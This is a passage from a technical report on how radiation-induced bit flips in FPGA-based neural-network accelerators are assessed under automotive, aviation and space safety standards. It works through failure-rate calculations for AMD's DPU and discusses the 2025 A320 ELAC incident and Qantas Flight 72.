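Frequent shutdowns are a nuisance, however, and may tempt drivers to ignore warnings. Without classification, designers have to treat every configuration upset as essential, according to AMD's *Reliability Estimation* (2023). In a million cars running the DPU design at once, this would cause a shutdown about every 1.4 hours. Ignoring upsets in non-essential bits would lengthen the interval to about 3.4 hours.

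ISO 26262 allows much more time to detect latent faults. For ASIL C and D, Part 5 accepts a detection interval of up to one power-up to power-down cycle, unless the safety concept sets another value. An SRAM-based FPGA reloads its configuration at each power-up, so an upset that disables a checking circuit normally lasts for one journey at most.

Even a longer-lasting latent upset would add little to the PMHF. If the output check fails at a rate of 5 FIT and the failure goes unnoticed for 10,000 hours of driving, the probability that the check is not working at a random moment in that period is about 1 in 40,000. Multiplied by the 10.8 FIT of critical errors, this adds about 0.0003 FIT, far less than the errors that a working check misses.

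### What certification of an FPGA covers

In November 2022, AMD completed the functional safety certification of its Zynq UltraScale+ family, as Elettronica Plus' *AMD* (2022) reported. The automotive versions have the same basic architecture as the XCZU9EG in the neutron tests. The level depends on the part of the chip, according to the company announcement *Xilinx*:

| Part of the chip | Main contents | Certified up to |
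|---|---|---|
| Low-power domain | Real-time processors | ASIL C |
| Full-power domain | Application processors | ASIL B |
| Programmable logic | FPGA fabric | ASIL B |

On a product page, AMD advertises "full ISO26262 ASIL-C level certification" for the same family. This is misleading for a neural network in the FPGA fabric, where the limit is ASIL B. AMD says its Artix UltraScale+ FPGAs are also certified up to ASIL B.

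The Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2, which Subaru has chosen, has an ASIL D certification. AMD's claim applies to the chip's processors when they run in lock-step, meaning that two processors do the same work and hardware compares the results. The neural network runs on a separate array of vector processors, so the claim does not show that the network's calculations meet ASIL D.

The certificate for the programmable logic also can't include a failure rate for the customer's accelerator, because AMD doesn't know which circuit the customer will load. The announcement lists the programmable logic's industrial rating as SC2, a systematic capability level from the related standard IEC 61508. This level concerns how well the developer avoided design faults, not how often particles cause random faults.

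Part 11 describes how a chipmaker can develop a component before knowing the final product. The chipmaker makes assumptions about how customers will use the component, and the company that builds it into a car has to verify those assumptions. In an example from ISO, a memory corrects single-bit errors and reports them to the processor. The chipmaker assumed that software would handle these reports, but the system designers left the software out for performance reasons, so the original safety analysis does not apply as it stands.

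AMD sells access to its safety manual, test libraries and assessment reports. The company that integrates the FPGA into a car still has to:

- calculate the failure rate of its own design, including the block RAM it uses and whether error correction is on;
- decide how the system responds to each error that the scrubber reports;
- show that detection and reaction fit within the fault-tolerant time interval;
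- test the complete item against its safety goals.

The scrubber can work alone, but according to AMD's *Applications* (2025), most systems add a supervisor that determines when to reset the application or reload the chip. This supervisor is part of the integrator's safety case.

The accelerator design also needs its own safety evidence, so an integrator that buys a ready-made engine such as the DPU needs safety information from the supplier. If there is none, Part 11 suggests that the only option may be to show that the design is proven in use. Failing that, the integrator has to treat the engine differently in the safety architecture, for instance by adding a second channel with a different design.

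Problems with safety mechanisms can still emerge after certification. AMD supplies a method for finding latent faults in configuration memory by comparing a checksum with a precalculated value. AMD's *Design Advisory for Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2025) warns that the two values may not match on some chips in the family. An integrator that missed this notice might have a check that reports faults in healthy hardware.

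ASIL B fabric can still contribute to an ASIL D function. The standard allows engineers to split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, each developed to ASIL B. For example, a camera network and a radar system might both have to detect an obstacle before the car brakes hard. This relaxes the development requirements for each element, but the hardware metrics for the safety goal remain at the ASIL D level. Engineers must also show that no single cause can make both elements fail, which is hard if both run on the same FPGA.

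### Mistakes by a network on healthy hardware

A neural network can misclassify an image even when every bit is correct. Low sun may hide a pedestrian, or the training images may have included too few people in wheelchairs. Part 5 explicitly excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, so these mistakes do not count towards its metrics.

A network's ordinary mistakes are also far more common than those caused by upsets. At 30 images per second, a network that classified 99.99% of images correctly would make about 11 mistakes an hour, compared with about 11 critical errors per billion hours in the DPU calculation. No FIT budget could accommodate the ordinary mistakes, so the system around the network has to tolerate them.

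ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of risk under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It applies when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, or when people misuse it in a foreseeable way. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as glare or an unusual vehicle, and assess what the car would do in them. They may then add a sensor, improve the network or restrict when the function operates.

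ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the 10 FIT limit. The developer sets criteria for acceptable risk and supports them by testing known hazardous scenarios and searching for unknown ones through simulation and road driving. This evidence normally comes from fault-free hardware, so it does not show how the network behaves after an upset.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components, so it connects the concerns of ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. It includes guidance on safety requirements for AI, selecting and checking training data, arguing that the system is safe enough, and monitoring after release. In the Chinese version of its article, *ISO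 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), UL expected the third edition of ISO 26262 to align with ISO/PAS 8800 and add guidance on machine learning.

A hardware fault and a network error can look identical in a car's records. A false "pedestrian" detection may come from a flipped configuration bit or from a shadow that the network never learned to recognise. If the car saved the exact image that the network received, engineers can run it again on a healthy copy of the accelerator. Getting the same wrong answer suggests a network error, while a correct answer suggests a hardware fault. This comparison works well for the DPU because its integer arithmetic gives the same result every time.

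## What ARP4754 and related guidance require in aircraft

ARP4754, the aviation industry's main guide to developing aircraft systems, describes a process in which a company works out what each aircraft function must do, how dangerous its failures would be, and how much evidence the design needs. More dangerous failures call for a higher development assurance level (DAL), on a scale from E (lowest) to A (highest). Limits on the probability of failures come from the airworthiness rules and the guidance that explains them, and ARP4754 itself sets no limit on upset rates.

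The current edition of ARP4754 is revision B, dated December 2023 (SAE International, *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*, 2023). SAE, an engineering society, developed it with the European standards body EUROCAE, whose edition is ED-79B. EUROCAE released ED-79B together with ED-135, the European equivalent of ARP4761A, which describes safety assessment methods such as fault trees (EUROCAE, 2023).

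### Which documents are binding

The binding rule on system safety for airliners is section 25.1309, found in both the American regulations (14 CFR Part 25) and the European certification specifications (CS-25). It requires that catastrophic failure conditions be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) give numerical probabilities for such terms in their advisory documents, AC 25.1309-1B and AMC 25.1309 respectively.

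Advisory documents are not law. They describe means of compliance that the authority already accepts, but a manufacturer can use another method if it convinces the authority that the method is adequate. ARP4754, SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*, has a similar status. It presents its contents as recommendations and was written with Part 25 and CS-25 in mind. Landi and Nicholson (2011), in *ARP4754A/ ED-79A*, link its spread to references to it in the official guidance on 25.1309.

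An FPGA also comes under DO-254 (ED-80 in Europe), which covers the design of airborne electronic hardware. The FAA (in AC 20-152A) and EASA (in AMC 20-152A) accept DO-254 for custom chips, including programmed FPGAs. Both documents add objectives for ready-made designs from other companies, such as AMD's DPU. DO-178C is the equivalent for software, including the program that sends images to the accelerator.

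Separate documents cover radiation. Part 1 of the standard IEC 62396 (IEC, 2016) defines the atmospheric radiation environment and explains how to design avionics for it. Part 3 (IEC, 2013) describes ways to handle upsets so that a system still meets its assurance level. SAE International's *AIR6219 Development of Atmospheric Neutron Single Event Effects Analysis* (2018) gives an example of an upset analysis for a safety assessment.

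EASA also has a certification memorandum on the subject, CM-AS-004, from January 2018. A later EASA bulletin, *Single Event Effects on Aircraft Systems caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2021), refers to the memorandum, IEC 62396 and ED-79A. None of this radiation guidance is law, but a manufacturer still has to meet 25.1309 and would struggle to do so without considering a known cause of failure.

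### Probability targets and assurance levels

Engineers first classify each failure condition, meaning the effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it. The classification determines both the probability target and the assurance level:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
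| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The targets are averages over a flight. The target for catastrophic failures equals 1 FIT, a tenth of the ASIL D limit for cars, and aircraft must meet it in a much stronger neutron flux.

The assurance level concerns design mistakes. A level A circuit needs more thorough requirements, reviews and tests than a level D circuit, but particles flip bits equally often in both if the circuits use the same memory cells. A high assurance level therefore does not replace an upset analysis.

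ARP4754 assigns one level to a function and a separate level to each hardware or software item that carries it out. The two levels can differ if independent items protect each other. For a hazardous condition, for example, two independent functions can both be at level C, or one can be at level B and the other as low as D.

### Neutrons at cruising altitude

About four-fifths of the atmosphere lies below an aircraft at 40,000 feet, so there is much less air above it to absorb cosmic-ray particles. Exposure also depends on latitude, because the Earth's magnetic field deflects more of these particles near the equator than near the poles. The factor of 500 that Agiakatsikas and colleagues use applies at 40,000 feet above 60 degrees latitude. IEC 62396 uses a nominal flux of 6,000 neutrons per cm² per hour at the same altitude and 45 degrees latitude, about 460 times the figure for New York.

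Upsets in flight are well documented. *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft* (Dyer, Ryden and colleagues) lists an autopilot that had a fault about every 200 flight hours. Its designers changed it after the faults turned out to vary with altitude and latitude. In a 1996 experiment by Saab, a four-megabit SRAM also had an upset about every 200 flight hours. At AMD's rate for 16 nm block RAM and 500 times the sea-level flux, four megabits would have an upset about every 33,000 hours. Modern memory is much less sensitive, but an accelerator has far more than four megabits of it.

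### The DPU at 40,000 feet

The neutron test of the unprotected DPU gave 10.8 FIT of critical errors and 20.8 FIT of crashes at sea level. At 500 times the flux:

critical errors: 10.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour × 500 = 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

critical errors and crashes: 31.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour × 500 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

| Failure condition | Target per hour | Critical errors alone | With crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
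| Major | 10⁻⁵ | Within the target | 1.6 times too high |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 54 times too high | 160 times too high |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 5,400 times too high | 16,000 times too high |

The unprotected DPU meets only the major target, and only if crashes don't contribute to the failure condition. Even then, its critical error rate is more than half of the target, which also has to cover the rest of the system. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,500 hours a year, it would produce about 19 critical errors a year.

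Moving the work from the FPGA fabric to the chip's processor might not solve the problem. In the same test campaign, the camera-tracking program ran only on the processor, and its combined rate of wrong outputs and crashes corresponds to 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at this altitude. All its wrong outputs were tolerable, but the crashes alone would occur at 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The factor of 500 is too high for many flights because aircraft spend time climbing and descending, and many routes stay at lower latitudes. If an aircraft spends two and a half hours of a three-hour flight at 500 times the sea-level flux and the other half hour at an average of 100 times, the average factor is 433, and the critical-error rate falls only to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

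The phase of flight matters more for a network with a brief task, such as recognising the runway. At 3,000 feet the neutron flux is only about twice that at sea level, so a 15-minute approach would have about a 5 in a billion chance of a new critical error. However, configuration upsets from the cruise can remain in the FPGA. After eight hours at 40,000 feet without scrubbing, there is about a 0.12% chance that one of the DPU design's essential bits has flipped. If 5% of these flips change a classification, as the beam test roughly suggests, about 6 approaches in 100,000 would begin with a harmful fault. Reloading the FPGA before the descent would remove nearly all of that risk and take about 15 seconds.

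### Taking one accelerator through the process

Suppose an airliner has cameras and a DPU that look for nearby aircraft, and the autopilot can turn or descend to avoid them. The process starts with the failure conditions, before anyone chooses a chip:

| Failure | Possible classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| False aircraft, no warning | Hazardous | A sudden manoeuvre could badly injure people without seat belts |
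| Missed aircraft, no warning | Major | Air traffic control and the existing collision-avoidance system still work |
| System off, with a warning | Minor | The crew can fly without it |

The false-aircraft condition is the most severe, so the function needs level B. The FPGA design inherits that level unless the architecture justifies a lower one. Under DO-254, the team has to trace requirements through the design to test results. As under ISO 26262, much of the evidence for a ready-made AI accelerator has to come from its supplier.

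The team then calculates the upset rate for the flux along the route and estimates what share of upsets would cause each failure condition. Without better data, it might assume that every critical error creates a false aircraft, which gives a rate of 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 54 times the target for hazardous failure conditions.

#### Adding a monitor

A monitor helps by turning a dangerous failure into a milder one with a looser target. If it catches 99% of critical errors and switches the system off in time, false aircraft occur at 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which meets the hazardous target. The monitor would have to catch at least about 98.1% to meet that target.

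The caught errors and the crashes together shut the system down at a rate of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is acceptable for a minor condition but slightly too high for a major one. A stricter monitor that reacted to every change in the network's scores could add up to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ shutdowns per hour because of tolerable errors. A better design would scrub the configuration and repeat the calculation before shutting down.

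A monitor in the same FPGA as the circuit it checks can fail together with that circuit, as a TMR voter can. Putting the monitor on a separate chip avoids failures caused by sharing the FPGA, although the two chips may still share a power supply.

#### Adding a dissimilar channel

If a false manoeuvre could be catastrophic, the rate would still be 54 times too high with the 99% monitor. The design would also break the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, since one upset that the monitor missed could do so.

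A second, independent channel changes the calculation because both channels now have to fail. Suppose the second channel has the same critical-error rate, the autopilot acts only when the two agree, and a fault lasts until the end of an eight-hour flight. The average rate at which both channels are wrong on the same flight is:

(5.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour)² × 8 hours = 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is below the catastrophic target, and the real risk is lower because the two channels would also have to report the same false aircraft. If losing both channels were catastrophic too, channel crashes would also count and the result would be 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, twice the target. Repairing each fault within a minute would reduce it to below 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

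These results assume that the two channels fail independently. If one in 5,400 critical errors affected both channels, those shared errors alone would reach the target rate for catastrophic failures. Two copies of the same network would also tend to make the same mistakes on the same images, even on healthy hardware. Designers therefore prefer a dissimilar channel, such as a radar with its own processor and software. ARP4761A includes methods for finding causes that could make both channels fail at once.

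#### Producing the evidence

A neutron beam can test a finished design directly against the hazardous target. If a test produces no failures, the upper limit of its 95% confidence range is about three. The required fluence at 6,500 neutrons per cm² per hour is therefore:

3 × 6,500 ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 2 × 10¹¹ neutrons per cm²

At ChipIr's usual intensity, this takes just under ten hours. Testing to the catastrophic target would take about 40 days of continuous beam time, so engineers have to combine beam results for each channel with fault injection and a fault tree.

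The test beam is about three million times as intense as the neutron flux at 40,000 feet, so two channels that would almost never fail together in flight could do so during testing. The team may need a weaker beam and a longer test, or separate tests of each channel.

### Solar storms

The calculations so far are for normal radiation levels. Large solar eruptions can send enough energetic protons into the atmosphere to raise the neutron flux for several hours. The proposed text of CM-AS-004, which Dyer and colleagues quote, mentions increases by a factor of 300 or more but covers only normal levels. Under that text, operators are expected to receive some warning and avoid high latitudes.

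This expectation looks optimistic after the storm of 11 November 2025. In *Expert comment*, Ryden and Dyer (2025) estimate that radiation at cruising altitudes briefly reached almost ten times its normal level. According to Dyer and colleagues, the radiation rose very quickly, most of it arrived in the first two hours, and the international advisory service for aviation issued no radiation warning. They think rapid reporting of current conditions is the best anyone can offer for the foreseeable future.

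The DPU's critical-error rate would be 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour at ten times the normal flux and about 1.6 × 10⁻³ per hour at 300 times. If 300 aircraft with unprotected DPUs flew through a storm at the higher flux for two hours, about one of them would have a critical error. These estimates are rough because storm particles have a different range of energies. A cautious designer would still check that the monitor and the repair mechanism can handle a few hundred times the normal upset rate. AMD's scrubber should be easily fast enough.

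### The Airbus A320 action in 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down by itself at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). The French investigation agency BEA reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a switchover between the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll.

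On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. Airbus' alert to operators, *ATA 27* (2025), identifies the problem only in the ELAC B flight-control computer running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier ELAC B software and all ELAC E software were unaffected.

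EASA and the FAA ordered airlines to fix affected aircraft before their next passenger flight. For most aircraft, the fix was to go back to the previous software, L103+. Airbus said about 6,000 aircraft might be affected, according to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft on the US register, but only about 550 had a configuration that might need the change. The FAA estimated three hours of work for each.

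Later documents are more cautious about the cause. The NTSB text in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026) lists the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. The investigation was still open in May 2026, according to *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026). In July, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order. The new directive still bans L104 on the affected aircraft but allows other approved ELACs as well as those with L103+. It describes an ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation.

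A solar storm is an unlikely explanation for the JetBlue incident. Ryden and Dyer found that radiation was normal on 30 October, nearly two weeks before the November storm, and called Airbus's reference to intense solar radiation "somewhat puzzling". A bit flipped by an ordinary cosmic-ray neutron remains a plausible cause, but nobody has published evidence of one on that flight.

The ELAC is a conventional flight-control computer made by Thales, not an AI accelerator. Airbus has not said publicly which chip or memory was vulnerable, and neither its alert nor the directives mention an FPGA. The case is relevant to accelerators because a software update apparently made existing hardware less tolerant of upsets.

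Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, guesses that L104 added a function that the other channel did not check and that the software did not protect its critical data well enough. On the Airbus A380's landing gear system, he and his colleagues kept three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted, so that the software could detect and repair a corrupted copy. A new network or a new DPU version could similarly weaken an accelerator's protection, so engineers should repeat the upset analysis after such changes.

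### Qantas Flight 72

Ryden and Dyer call the JetBlue incident "uncannily similar" to an accident on 7 October 2008, when a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched down sharply off Western Australia. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. Dyer and colleagues consider cosmic radiation "probably implicated", but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) did not draw as strong a conclusion.

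The ATSB's final report in 2011 traced the accident to two problems. One of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units sent false spikes in its data on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight-control computers normally filtered out such spikes, but a flaw in their algorithm let through two spikes a particular interval apart. The computers then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft wasn't stalling.

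The ATSB could not establish what made the unit send false data. It had too little evidence to decide whether a single-event effect was involved. The same unit had failed in a similar way in 2006, and another unit of the same type did so in December 2008. The first unit's repeat failure suggests that it had some weakness of its own, although a particle could still have triggered the fault.

The flaw in the algorithm is the better-supported lesson. The aircraft had three reference units, but redundancy did not help because the computers mishandled false data from one unit. A DPU with a working second channel could fail in the same way if the software comparing the channels responded badly to a brief disagreement.

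ATSB's *Single event effect general risk to avionics* notes that, at the time of the investigation, there were no specific certification requirements for single-event effects and designers had only recently received formal guidance. IEC 62396 and EASA's memorandum have since provided much of the missing guidance.

According to Astronomy, the accident was the only one of its kind in over 28 million flight hours. That is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, below the target for a hazardous condition, though one event is too few to estimate the rate precisely. A design that meets its target can therefore still cause injuries in a large fleet.

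### Guidance on machine learning

ARP4754 and DO-254 rely on tracing each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it. This works for the DPU's address counters but not for a trained network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise an aircraft at five kilometres". SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. It mainly covers networks that finish learning before they enter service, including their training data, training process and transfer to hardware.

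ARP6983/ED-324 was still a draft in 2025. Even after publication, the FAA or EASA would have to recognise it before it became an accepted means of compliance, as they did with DO-254. In November 2025, EASA proposed its own detailed guidance on trustworthy AI for public comment. Without accepted guidance, a company that wants to certify a neural network has to agree with the authority on the evidence for each project.

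Even with a machine-learning standard, the FPGA would still need the upset analysis and hardware evidence under DO-254, and the complete function would have to meet 25.1309. The standard could help where machine-learning and hardware assurance overlap, for instance by requiring tests of the quantised network on the actual accelerator rather than only tests of the original network on a workstation.

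### Spacecraft

Radiation requirements for satellites usually come from the customer's contract. Satellites don't go through airliner certification, and 25.1309 does not apply to them. European projects often use the ECSS standards, which cover the space environment, radiation testing of components and FPGA development. NASA has its own standards. The project team adapts these standards to the orbit, the mission length and the consequences of a failure.

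To meet these requirements, a satellite designer needs heavy-ion and proton cross-sections instead of the DPU's neutron results, and must also plan for total ionising dose. Contracts often require that no ion below a certain LET, commonly around 60 MeV·cm²/mg, can cause destructive latch-up.

The acceptable rate of upsets also varies much more in space missions than in aviation. A cloud detector on an Earth-observation satellite might be allowed to lose one image in a hundred, while a network that guides a docking would need far stronger protection for a few hours. Some spacecraft can even tolerate long interruptions. According to Astronomy, engineers traced a software error on the Mars rover Perseverance to a radiation upset that stopped operations for several days. The rover could wait for instructions from Earth, but a system on an airliner in flight has to keep working or hand over to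 one that can.
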